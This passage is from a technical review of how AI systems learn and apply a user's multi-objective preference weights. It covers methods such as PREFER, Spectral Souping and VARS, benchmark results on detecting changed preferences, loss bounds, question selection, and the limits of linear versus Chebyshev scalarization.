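The gain on held-out history is tiny partly because the initial weights, estimated from the rest of the same user's reviews, already had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the target, which left almost nothing to learn. The GPT-5-mini test is the most independent, since GPT-5-mini judged the finished summaries and never saw PREFER's weights. All five personas benefited by the last quarter of the rounds, but the size of the average gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.049. Roy and colleagues don't report a change of taste in any of these three tests, so their evidence on drift comes only from the easier simulation.

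Keeping explicit weights may matter more than updating them by mirror descent. In a comparison on three simulated users, PREFER averaged 0.701 in the final rounds, and Thompson sampling, which draws weights at random from a Bayesian posterior, averaged 0.696. A small language model that selected the sentences itself averaged 0.474 with recent scores in its prompt and 0.468 without them. However, the simulated users' scores were based on PREFER's aspects, which favours methods that use them.

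Roy and colleagues also asked 61 people to compare summaries of film and television reviews. When given a viewing scenario, participants preferred the summary written for that scenario to a generic one in 69.9% of comparisons. This supports personalized summaries but doesn't test the weight updates.

### Spectral Souping learns how to combine specialists

PREFER changes which evidence the language model receives. Spectral Souping, the method that Shen and colleagues adapted for their comparison with BPM, changes the model's behaviour directly. Chow and colleagues train a set of specialists in advance and use each user's feedback to learn how to combine them. In one version, the combined model scores each possible next word $a$ as

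$$\ell_{\text{ref}}(a) + \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big[\ell_k(a) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(a)\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's score and $\ell_k$ is that of specialist $k$. The coefficients $\lambda_k$, which can be negative, are mixing proportions rather than trade-off weights.

The specialists also serve as scorers. If a specialist makes an answer more probable than the original model does, the answer gets a higher score from that specialist. Learning the coefficients from a user's choices is then a logistic regression. Chow and colleagues propose an update for each new choice:

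$$\lambda' = \lambda + (1-\sigma)\,S\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ holds the chosen answer's advantage according to each specialist, $\sigma$ is the probability the system had given to that choice, and $S$ measures its remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. An expected choice changes little and a surprising one changes more.

Every comparison reduces $S$, and no step in the update raises it. With a single specialist, an initial uncertainty of 1 and an advantage of 1, a choice the system gave 50% odds moves the coefficient by about 0.4. After forty earlier comparisons with evenly split answers, the same choice moves it by about 0.04. Spectral Souping therefore learns during use, but this update assumes the user's taste stays the same.

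Chow and colleagues tested the method on general chat, on writing prompts for an image generator over five turns, and on sleep coaching. They used simulated users that the specialists had not trained on. There were five per task according to the main text, but eight for chat according to an appendix. Compared with a model trained separately on each user's feedback, Spectral Souping achieved on average 83% of the performance for chat, 88% for images and 72% for coaching.

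The choice of specialists may explain the lower figure for coaching. The 15 coaching specialists represented levels of five personality traits, while the simulated users scored tone, understanding and the quality of the advice. Coaching performance also fell sharply with fewer than 13 of the 15 specialists, while the thresholds were 7 of 30 for chat and 5 of 32 for images.

### A lasting vector and a session vector

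A chat assistant also has to separate what a user always wants from what they want this afternoon. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, do this with two vectors per user. Their system, VARS, extracts short notes from conversations, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". For each request it ranks the stored notes and puts the top three in the language model's prompt. Notes that apply to every request skip the ranking. The ranking score of note $m$ is

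$$s_0(m) + (2\,z_L + 5\,z_S)\cdot v_m,$$

where $s_0$ is the note's relevance to the request, $v_m$ represents its content as 256 numbers, $z_L$ is the lasting vector and $z_S$ is the session vector.

VARS uses these vectors to steer memory retrieval and never to score an answer, so they are not reward weights. None of their 256 coordinates stands for a named quality such as brevity. The vectors can make answers shorter only if a note about brevity is already in memory.

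VARS updates both vectors using the user's next message. Words such as "redo" move them away from the notes just used, and words such as "thanks" move them closer. The lasting vector carries over from one session to the next. The session vector starts each session at zero and loses a tenth of its value every turn, but it learns five times as fast and counts for more in the ranking. A remark initially affects the current session's ranking about twelve times as strongly through the session vector as through the lasting one. VARS thus handles the step-size problem in practice by adapting quickly within a session and slowly over the long term.

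VARS is also designed to limit the effect of misleading replies. It reduces the signal if the user's next message changes the subject, because a new topic gives little evidence about the previous answer. If the user complains although the retrieved notes matched the request, VARS makes only a small update, on the assumption that the language model made the mistake. When Hao and colleagues removed this second safeguard in an analysis of their logs, the vectors grew far too large and drifted in direction.

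In a test on maths and coding tasks with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions per user, VARS completed 55.2% of tasks. A system that writes a summary after each session completed 54.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. VARS ran out of turns in 26.4% of sessions, compared with 28.8% for the summary system, and its users wrote about 7% less. Both reductions were statistically significant, though only narrowly for sessions that ran out of turns.

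The same system without the vectors ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions. The lasting vector probably explains little of that gap. Its average length after 60 sessions was only 0.0033, so if the note vectors have a length near 1, it changes a note's ranking score by less than 0.01, which is only enough to reorder notes that were almost tied. The session vector can have a larger effect, but a smaller test found only weak evidence that either vector helps. Success was 74.0% with both vectors, 72.7% with the session vector alone, 71.3% with the lasting vector alone and 70.0% with neither. Each figure comes from 150 sessions, so the highest and lowest differ by only six sessions.

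### Do assistants notice a change by themselves?

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) test in *HorizonBench* whether language models notice changed preferences in ordinary conversation. They generated six months of chats for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences. For example, one restaurant owner wants comforting stories in September but step-by-step plans by November. The model must pick which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

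The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the full history.

All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. It made up 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, instead of 25%. Nearly all of this excess comes from the questions generated with OpenAI's o3, where the share was 38.2%. On questions from the other two generators, it was 25.7% and 24.6%. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty had little to do with change. The outdated reply made up a larger share of errors in some other versions of the test, such as 47.7% when the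 user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks.

In a matched-evidence test with 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event, or later expressed the new preference. This cut the median input from 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change. The table shows the percentage of all answers that were correct or outdated.

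| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model. With only the relevant ones left, more than half of each model's errors came from choosing the outdated reply, so finding the right passage in a long history was not the only difficulty.

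Stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points, and an unrelated sentence in the same place had no effect. The evidence for Gemini 4 Argon is weaker, because stating the change added 11 points but an unrelated sentence also added about 5. Even with the change stated, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated reply in almost a quarter of cases.

People can usually infer the new preference. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the life event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. They had an easier task than the models because they chose among short labels rather than full replies.

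Searching the history doesn't solve the problem. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less than the 22.1% expected from a random selection of the same size. A message about a new job has few words in common with a request for encouragement. VARS may have a similar weakness, since it also starts by looking for notes that resemble the request, and a note about an old preference still resembles it.

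### A new taste, a new task or a bad reply

Repeated contradictions help a system distinguish a changed preference from a noisy reply. Suppose a user contradicts the system's estimate 10% of the time while their taste is stable and 90% of the time after it has changed. If the system starts with a 2% probability of a change, one contradictory reply raises it to 16%, two in a row to 62% and three to 94%. A system that waits for the second or third reply before making a large update avoids most overreactions with only a short delay.

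A system has reason to react sooner when it learns of an event in the user's life. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about events they had planned and six preferences that each event might affect. After 17.5% of the events that took place, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This implies a probability of roughly 8% that any one preference changed. Starting from 8%, one contradictory reply raises the probability of a change to 44%, and two raise it to 88%. The true starting probability may be lower, because the calculation doesn't subtract the amount that ratings vary over two weeks without any event.

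Counting replies fails when they share a cause, such as a new task. A lawyer who normally wants every caveat may choose short answers all afternoon while working from a phone. Ten such choices would look like a change of taste, but feedback on the next contract would show whether the lawyer still wants the caveats. A system could keep separate weights for each kind of task and change the shared weights only when feedback from several tasks supports the same change. This requires repeated visits by the same person, which the Chatbot Arena data mostly lack.

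An unrepresentative first session does the most damage in a system whose step size shrinks over time. Suppose the step size in round $t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+t}$, one of the schedules that PREFER's formula allows. Cancelling ten misleading ratings at the start then takes about twenty equally strong opposite ratings. The lasting vector in VARS has a constant learning rate, so the first session has no special influence, but its effect still doesn't fade without new feedback. A more cautious design would use the first session's feedback only within that session, and add it to the lasting estimate once feedback from a second session is consistent with it.

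Asking the user is often quicker than waiting for more evidence. If the assistant asks, "Should I keep answers short from now on, or just today?", it can learn from the reply whether the user's taste has changed or only their task. The reply would also give the model an explicit statement like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 27% to 49%.

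## How an error in the weights becomes a loss for the user

Every estimate of a user's weights is somewhat wrong, but users see only the outputs, so an error harms them only if it leads the system to pick a worse one. The loss is the difference in value, under the user's true weights, between the best available output and the one the system picks.

### A bound on the loss

Write $w$ for the true weights and $\hat w$ for the estimate. Let $y^*$ be the best output under the true weights and $\hat y$ the best under the estimate. The loss is $w\cdot r(y^*) - w\cdot r(\hat y)$. Since $\hat y$ is the best output under the estimate, $\hat w\cdot r(y^*) - \hat w\cdot r(\hat y)$ is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the loss can't make the result smaller. Therefore

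$$\text{loss} \;\le\; (w-\hat w)\cdot\big(r(y^*)-r(\hat y)\big) \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i |w_i-\hat w_i|\Big)\,\max_i \big|r_i(y^*)-r_i(\hat y)\big|.$$

An error in the weights can lead the system to choose a different output from the one that is best under the user's true weights. The user's loss is at most the total absolute error in the weights multiplied by the largest difference between the two outputs on any one score. If the weights are off by 0.1 in total and no score differs by more than 0.5, the loss is at most 0.05. Even a large error in the weights causes little loss if the two outputs have nearly the same scores.

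### A curved front and a choice between two outputs

Suppose the achievable scores form a quarter-circle, $r_1^2 + r_2^2 = 1$, and the system can produce any point on it. The best point for a weight vector is then the vector divided by its length. For a user with true weights (0.8, 0.2), the best value is 0.825.

| Estimated weights | Scores of the chosen output | Value to the user | Loss | Bound |
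|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.970, 0.243) | 0.825 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.919, 0.394) | 0.814 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.832, 0.555) | 0.777 | 0.048 | 0.125 |

Halving the error cuts the loss by a factor of about 4.6. At the user's best point, a small step along the front gains almost as much on one dimension as it loses on the other, so small errors cause very little loss. On this front the loss is exactly $\lVert w\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true and estimated weights. For small angles, the loss grows with the square of $\theta$. The loss falls more than fourfold here because the angle falls by slightly more than half, from 19.7 to 9.2 degrees.

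When the system chooses between two finished outputs, by contrast, a larger error in the weights can cause a smaller loss. Suppose the outputs score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights are (0.55, 0.45), so the user prefers the first output by 0.1. An estimate of (0.95, 0.05) has a total error of 0.8, but the system still selects the first output and the user loses nothing. An estimate of (0.49, 0.51) has a total error of 0.12, but it leads the system to select the second output, and the user loses 0.1. The bound on the loss for that estimate is 0.12, close to the actual loss, so the bound can't be tightened much in general. An estimate of (0, 1) is even further from the true weights, but the loss is still 0.1.

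A model that adjusts smoothly to its weights should behave more like the quarter-circle, while a system that selects from a few candidates should behave more like the pair.

### Accurate weights and good behaviour

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measured how well the error in estimated weights predicts later losses. They simulated a self-driving car with four features, such as speed and distance to another vehicle. For each of 40 random users, they generated 200 estimates of the weights and found the best path under each estimate in one traffic situation. They then tested the same estimates in five other situations. The loss in the new situations had a correlation of 0.28 with the error in the weights, based on cosine similarity, and 0.92 with the loss in the original situation. With more features, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.80.

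However, weights that give a low loss on one task don't always do so on another. Wilde and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a building with 18 marked areas, each with its own penalty or reward. Neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because a route that avoids an area reveals little about how much the user minds the robot entering it. A system that will face new tasks still needs reasonably accurate weights, including for dimensions that hardly affect the current task.

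The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues shows that a large error in the weights can cause only a small loss. They averaged 26 people's weights over six outcomes and trained an allocation policy on the averages. In a simulation based on 2019 records, this policy achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight. A simple rule that always picks the patient expected to gain the most years of life achieved 92%. Years of life gained had an average weight of only 0.37, so putting all the weight on it would be a total error of 1.26 out of a possible 2. The existing US policy achieved 66%, so the choice of policy could still matter a great deal.

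### Shao and colleagues' guarantee

These examples measure the loss for particular estimates. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that covers the whole process from the user's answers to the final behaviour. The setting is a sequential decision problem, such as planning a commute, in which the system knows how each action affects each objective. The user compares policies, which are complete rules for acting, and calls two policies indistinguishable if their values to the user differ by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

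The method starts with the best policy for each objective alone. The user compares these policies, and the one they prefer becomes the benchmark. Without asking the user any questions, the system then adds policies that score as highly as possible in directions the earlier ones don't cover. It then measures how much each added policy is worth to the user relative to the benchmark.

Suppose a commuter cares about speed and scenery. Route A scores (10, 2), route B scores (4, 8), and staying at home scores (0, 0). The commuter prefers A, so A is the benchmark. The system now offers B against a gamble: take A with some probability and otherwise stay at home. The commuter prefers B when the probability is 50%, prefers the gamble at 75%, and can't decide at 62.5%. B is therefore worth 0.625 times as much as A:

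$$0.625\,(10w_1 + 2w_2) = 4w_1 + 8w_2.$$

This gives $w_1 = 3w_2$, or weights of (0.75, 0.25). With more objectives, each added policy gives another equation of this kind, and the system solves them together.

For $k$ objectives, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $k\log(k/\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, $k\log(k/\epsilon)$ is about 45 for five objectives and 100 for ten, though the actual counts also depend on a constant. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller raises the figure for five objectives only to 61, because each answer in the search halves the remaining range. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any method for finding $d$ linear weights to within a distance $\epsilon$ needs at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons, so the growth can't be much slower.

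The guarantee on the final policy is weaker. In the better of two versions, the loss is at most proportional to

$$k^{13/6}\,\epsilon^{1/3}.$$

The user would have to notice differences eight times smaller to halve this bound. Asking more questions doesn't help if the user can't tell the remaining options apart. Going from five objectives to ten multiplies the bound by 4.5. In the other version, which doesn't require setting a threshold in advance, the same change can multiply the bound by about 14,000. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the cube root is the best possible.

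The proof holds even if some weights are inaccurate. In one example, the chosen policies have values (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, $\eta$), where $\eta$ is tiny. The user can hardly distinguish the first policy from the third, so the estimate of the third weight may be far off. But the system chose the third policy because no other policy scores higher in that direction, so the error has little effect on the value of any policy. The better version ignores such directions.

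The guarantee holds only if the user has linear preferences and judges gambles by their average outcome. A commuter who dislikes risk might call B and the gamble equal only at 75%, and the equation would then give a speed weight of 0.65 instead of 0.75. Policies are also hard to read, so Shao and colleagues show how to replace each one with at most $k+1$ example runs and their probabilities. The user might then compare a drive that takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour.

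Another requirement is that the user never chooses the worse of two policies they can tell apart. When Zilberstein and colleagues simulated noisy answers, error grew the most for a related method that runs a binary search for each attribute. Their own method had 30% less error. It first makes about 30 cuts through the middle of the remaining weights, then eliminates candidates by having the user rank samples of them. Their participants needed 17 to 74 comparisons. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the participants' answers to ten further comparisons each. The figure rises to 91.2% after forgiving errors where the predicted gap in value was at most 0.1, so most of the wrong predictions were for pairs with fairly close predicted values.

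### Errors that more answers don't cure

New answers from the user can correct many errors, including those that arise because earlier comparisons left a weight undetermined, a language model misread a request, or the user's tastes changed, but they can't repair a model that leaves out something the user cares about.

Suppose a user of the chat assistant has weights of 0.4 for thoroughness, 0.2 for brevity and 0.4 for friendliness, but the system doesn't score friendliness. In the comparisons, the shorter output is always friendlier by the same amount. The user's choices then perfectly fit weights of 0.4 for thoroughness and 0.6 for brevity, and a thousand more such comparisons would only make the system more confident in those weights. Later, the system has to choose between P, which scores 0.8 for thoroughness and 0.3 for brevity, and Q, which scores 0.4 and 0.9. P is longer but also friendlier,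 with a friendliness of 0.9 against 0.3 for Q. The system picks Q because it calculates a value of 0.70 for Q and 0.50 for P. The user's true values are 0.46 for Q and 0.74 for P, so the user loses 0.28. The bound still holds if it counts friendliness as a dimension with an estimated weight of zero.

Choosing questions well doesn't solve this problem. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose choices depended on features, combinations of features or decision rules that the learning system couldn't represent. When the mismatch was large, active query selection did about as well as asking random questions. At best, active selection finds the closest model among those the system considers, which may still predict the person's choices badly.

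Developers who suspect that a particular dimension is at fault can direct questions at it. In two test environments, *Stove* and *Coffee*, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) started with a prior over which features the existing reward leaves underspecified, and recovered the true reward in fewer comparisons than the baselines. But when explanations of the faulty features guided the questions, the system quickly learned about those features and learned nothing about how to balance them against the others. Learning how to weigh a new dimension therefore requires comparisons that trade it off against the old ones.

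Inaccurate scores cause a similar problem. If a scorer overrates the thoroughness of padded answers by 0.3, a user with a thoroughness weight of 0.7 can lose up to 0.21 even if the system has the exact weights. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates the two sources of error for systems that infer features from an imperfect model of their surroundings. The error in the learned reward includes a term for errors in the features, added to the usual term for having too few answers.

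A uniform change of units is harmless if the system learns and applies the weights on the same scale. The trouble starts when a developer changes the scale afterwards. In the earlier example, doubling the thoroughness scores made equal weights select P instead of Q, which costs that user 0.1 on the original scale. Converting the weights fixes this. If the range of dimension $i$ grows by a factor $T_i$ and the new scale again runs from 0 to 1, the correct new weight is

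$$w_i' = \frac{T_i\,w_i}{\sum_j T_j\,w_j}.$$

### People who ignore the range

A computer can apply the formula easily, but people who state their own weights seldom follow it. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, such as the number of break-ins per year, and asked for new weights. They had told the students to take ranges into account. Twenty students gave usable answers, for a total of 40 new weights. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five stayed the same. Only one of the 40 was correct, and most of those that moved in the right direction moved too little.

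A second experiment used a much simpler problem. Three cars differed only in fuel economy and in how heavy they were, and students learned that the experimenter gave these attributes weights of 0.667 and 0.333. Then the fuel economy of every car doubled, which also doubled the difference between the best and worst fuel economy. The correct new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Of 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no, and only five gave the right numbers. Another group was told that the weights had to change. Of the 21 whose answers the researchers could analyse, 14 moved the weights in the wrong direction, though the wording may have confused them.

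On the quarter-circle front, using weights of 0.667 and 0.333 instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the user's weighted score by about 0.02. The loss can be larger when the options are separate. Suppose one car is better by 0.4 on fuel economy and another is better by 1 on weight. The incorrect weights favour the second car by 0.333 to 0.267, but the correct weights favour the first by 0.32 to 0.20, so a buyer who gets the second car loses 0.12.

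Such reversals were rare in the first experiment, where the students' revised weights and the correctly adjusted ones gave different best options in only three of 40 cases. But most of the required changes were small, so this is weak evidence about larger changes in range.

Monat lists an average of 0.34 for both von Nitzsch and Weber's later study and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler, on the index where 1 means full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber found less bias with a regression procedure than with direct ratios. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave more weight to the most important attribute than importance ratings or swing weighting did.

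Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people judge importance with some plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise it for a particular set of options. Monat's wider scales are based on the same idea. He tested them with 42 students and staff who compared three cars. The participants set the ends of the price and fuel-economy scales at values they considered very poor and excellent. On these scales, everyone's results ranked the cars in the order Monat considered correct. With swing weights and scales that covered only the three cars, six people's results reversed the two weaker cars, but 41 of the 42 still had the same best car.

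This is a reason for an AI system not to rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 within every new pool of candidates. If it did, a difference of a few words could decide the choice among almost equally brief answers, as $200 did in Monat's earlier car example.

### When to ask again

More questions are useful only if the user's answers could change the output. If every plausible weight vector selects the same output for a request, the system can stop asking, even if it is still unsure of the weights. AMPLe's halving rule doesn't check for this, so it could keep dividing a range of weights that all lead to the same output.

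Wilde and colleagues choose questions by the possible loss instead. They look for two plausible weight vectors whose best paths would be the worst substitutes for each other, and ask the user to compare those paths. In simulations with the 18-area building, this method found the best path for nearly all users within five questions. A method that maximizes information about the weights still had an average loss of about 15% after eight questions, although the two methods had equally large weight errors. With the four-feature car, both methods ended with similar losses, but the simulated users answered 94% of Wilde and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 84% of the others, because paths that differ greatly in value are easier to compare.

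*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes the expected value of information, a rule that favours the question expected to improve the final recommendation the most. Suppose a system must choose between outputs scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), and assigns a 60% probability to the user's first weight being 0.6 and a 40% probability to it being 0.3. The most probable weight favours the first output, which has an expected value of 0.48. The average weight, also 0.48, favours the second output, which has an expected value of 0.52. As with the Arena router, the system should use the average.

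If the system had the correct weight, it could pick the right output each time, and the expected value would rise to 0.64. A perfectly reliable answer from the user therefore adds 0.12. If the user answers correctly only 80% of the time, the answer adds 0.064. Asking makes sense only when the interruption reduces the value to the user by less than the answer adds.

Showing the user both outputs can be better than asking a question first, because the user's choice both answers the question and selects the final output. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* proves that, under very general assumptions, the best set of options to offer a user is also the best next question. Showing both outputs suits a photo caption or a travel route better than a long report, because few people want to read two versions of a long report. When a second output would be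 a burden and the possible loss is small, the system can act on the average weights.

All these calculations rely on the system's own model, so they can't detect a missing dimension. In the friendliness example, the system would estimate that another question was worth almost nothing, just before causing the user a loss of 0.28. A practical check is to keep some comparisons out of the fitting, as Zilberstein and colleagues did, and see how well the weights predict them. These comparisons should include outputs unlike the earlier ones, since a set in which the shorter output was always friendlier would hide the problem. If the weights often predict the wrong choice between outputs whose scores differ clearly, asking users why they chose an output is likely to help more than another round of the same comparisons.

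## Trade-offs that no linear weight vector can select

A user's choices may not fit any set of weights, even if the system scores every quality the user cares about, because people don't always choose by adding up weighted scores. Suppose the chat assistant has three possible responses to one request. Response A scores (1, 0) for thoroughness and brevity, B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4). All three are on the Pareto front, since A is better than C only on thoroughness and B is better than C only on brevity.

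With a thoroughness weight of $w_1$, the weighted sum is $w_1$ for A, $1-w_1$ for B, and 0.4 for C. Either A or B always has a sum of at least 0.5, so C never has the highest and is therefore an unsupported point.

On a plot of the two scores, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum means pushing this line outward as far as the achievable points allow. C sits in a dent behind the line from A to B, so the moving line always passes C before it reaches the farther of A and B. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why weighted sums reach every part of a Pareto curve only when the curve is convex. For scores that a system maximizes, a convex curve is one that bulges outward, like the quarter-circle used earlier to measure losses. Changing the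 units of the scores doesn't help, because it stretches the dent and the line together.

### What the methods infer from a user who prefers C

Many people would prefer C, because an exhaustive essay and a one-word reply can both be useless to someone who needs a fairly complete answer in a reasonable time. But no thoroughness weight is consistent with that preference, since choosing C over A requires a weight below 0.4 and choosing C over B requires one above 0.6.

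A Bradley–Terry fit still returns an estimate. The probability of the two choices is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.4-w_1}{\tau}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_1-0.6}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. For any fixed temperature $\tau$, this is highest at $w_1 = 0.5$. The fitted weights are then (0.5, 0.5), which value A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.4, so the system ranks the user's favourite last. Asking the same two questions again only makes it more confident. If the system also estimates the temperature, these answers push it up, because random choice explains them better than any weights do.

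AMPLe selects the weights that contradict the fewest answers. Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 contradict both answers and more extreme weights contradict only one, so AMPLe would infer that this user favors one score over the other. PReF allows negative coefficients, which can fit both answers. With −1 on each score, C is worth −0.8 and A and B are each worth −1, but the system would then prefer a response scoring (0, 0) to all three.

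Repeating a comparison can help diagnose the problem. A user who chooses at random will often change their answer, whereas this user will keep picking C. Consistent answers that no weights can predict suggest that the weighted sum is the wrong utility function, or that C has a quality the system doesn't score.

### A coin flip between two extremes

One objection is that C shouldn't be on the front. A system that flips a fair coin between A and B has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both dimensions. Any two policies can be mixed this way, so the expected scores of all randomized policies form a convex set, which has no dents. Every Pareto-optimal expected outcome therefore maximizes a weighted sum for some weight vector. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits earlier work with proving this for reinforcement learning and gives a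 counterexample showing that it can fail when policies must be deterministic.

The objection assumes that the user cares about averages. Suppose instead that this user values each answer by the lower of its two scores, and write $u$ for that utility function. For the coin flip,

$$u(\mathbb{E}[r]) = \min(0.5,\,0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(r)] = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 0.$$

The coin flip never gives the user a balanced answer, even though its average looks balanced, while C is worth 0.4 to them every time. A company that processes thousands of documents and tracks only its total cost and error rate may care only about averages. But someone reading a single contract summary gains nothing from the other summary they might have received.

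A deterministic model can produce the same misleading average by answering half of all prompts thoroughly and the other half briefly. Plotted fronts usually use averages across prompts, so a smooth, outward-bulging front doesn't show that users get balanced answers to individual requests.

The problem is most direct when a system selects from finished candidates, because the weighted sum will never select C even if it is in the pool. Such candidates needn't be rare. If two scores were independent and uniformly distributed, a pool of 64 candidates would have an average of 4.7 on its Pareto front, about one of them unsupported. Many unsupported candidates lie only just behind the line, though, so the user may lose little when the system passes over them.

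Linear weights also give poor control over averages. Any thoroughness weight above 0.5 always produces A, and any weight below 0.5 always produces B. At exactly 0.5, all mixtures tie, so if a user wants A 70% of the time, no weight selects that mixture. Qiu and colleagues find that in some situations linear weights control randomized policies less well than the Chebyshev rule described below.

### What a reference model changes

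Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When the model only has to choose one response, the best policy for weights $w$ is

$$\pi_w(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\cdot r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

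where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a third each and $\beta$ is 0.1. At equal weights, the trained policy produces A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time. A thoroughness weight of 0.6 raises A to 79%. The sudden jump between A and B has become a gradual change.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that this holds more generally for reinforcement learning with two objectives. The penalty makes the problem strongly convex when a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state. Each weight then has exactly one best policy, and moving the weight from 0 to 1 covers the whole front of penalized scores.

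No weights raise the balanced answer, C, above 16% in this example, even though the reference model produced it a third of the time. If the reference model produced C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the trained policy would give C about 60% of the time at equal weights. The user would then get mostly balanced answers because the reference model already produced them often, even though the reward shifts probability towards the extremes, A and B.

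The result also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a family of merged models is much more restricted. Flipping a coin between two specialists gives average scores on the straight line that joins theirs, while averaging their parameters can give a model that scores below that line. Jiang, Huang and Chen found that merged models missed the front in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game that trades travel time against the value of the treasure. The evenly spaced merges had a hypervolume (the size of the region of scores that they match or beat) 20% smaller than that of policies trained at well-chosen weights. Lee and colleagues found that the front of Bone Soups collapsed for some of the reward mixtures its specialists train on, including one its developers recommend.

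*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that linear weights are especially limited when language models learn from their own fresh outputs, because the scores depend on the parameters in a highly non-convex way. But whether linear weights can reach every trade-off depends on the shape of the set of achievable scores, and non-convexity in the parameters alone does not create a dent in that set. The penalized problem that Jiang, Huang and Chen study is also non-convex in the policy, yet linear weights reach its whole front.

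### Chebyshev scalarization

A different rule can select C. Chebyshev scalarization starts from an ideal point $z^*$, which holds the best achievable value of each score taken separately. It then picks the output whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

$$\min_y\; \max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i^* - r_i(y)\big).$$

In the example, the ideal point is (1, 1). A falls short by 1 on brevity, B falls short by 1 on thoroughness, and C falls short by 0.6 on both. The table gives each response's largest weighted shortfall, so lower is better.

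| Thoroughness weight | A | B | C | Chebyshev choice | Linear choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 | B | B |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | C | A or B |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | C | A |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | A | A |

C wins when the Chebyshev weight on thoroughness is between 0.375 and 0.625. The two answers that no linear weights could fit therefore imply that this user's weight is in that range.

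A linear weight is an exchange rate, such as how much brevity a user would give up for a little more thoroughness, while a Chebyshev weight sets how strictly to limit the shortfall on a dimension. On a smooth front, the Chebyshev rule normally picks the point where the weighted shortfalls are equal, so weights of (0.7, 0.3) allow a thoroughness shortfall three sevenths the size of the brevity shortfall. A system that inferred weights with one rule can't reuse them with the other, because the same weight can select different points. For example, a weight of 0.6 selects A under the linear rule and C under the Chebyshev rule.

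The choice also depends on the ideal point. If a developer wrongly believed that a brevity score of 2 was achievable, they would set the ideal point at (1, 2), and equal weights would select B instead of C. Developers rarely know the true ideal point, so some use the best score that training has reached so far on each dimension and update it as the model improves.

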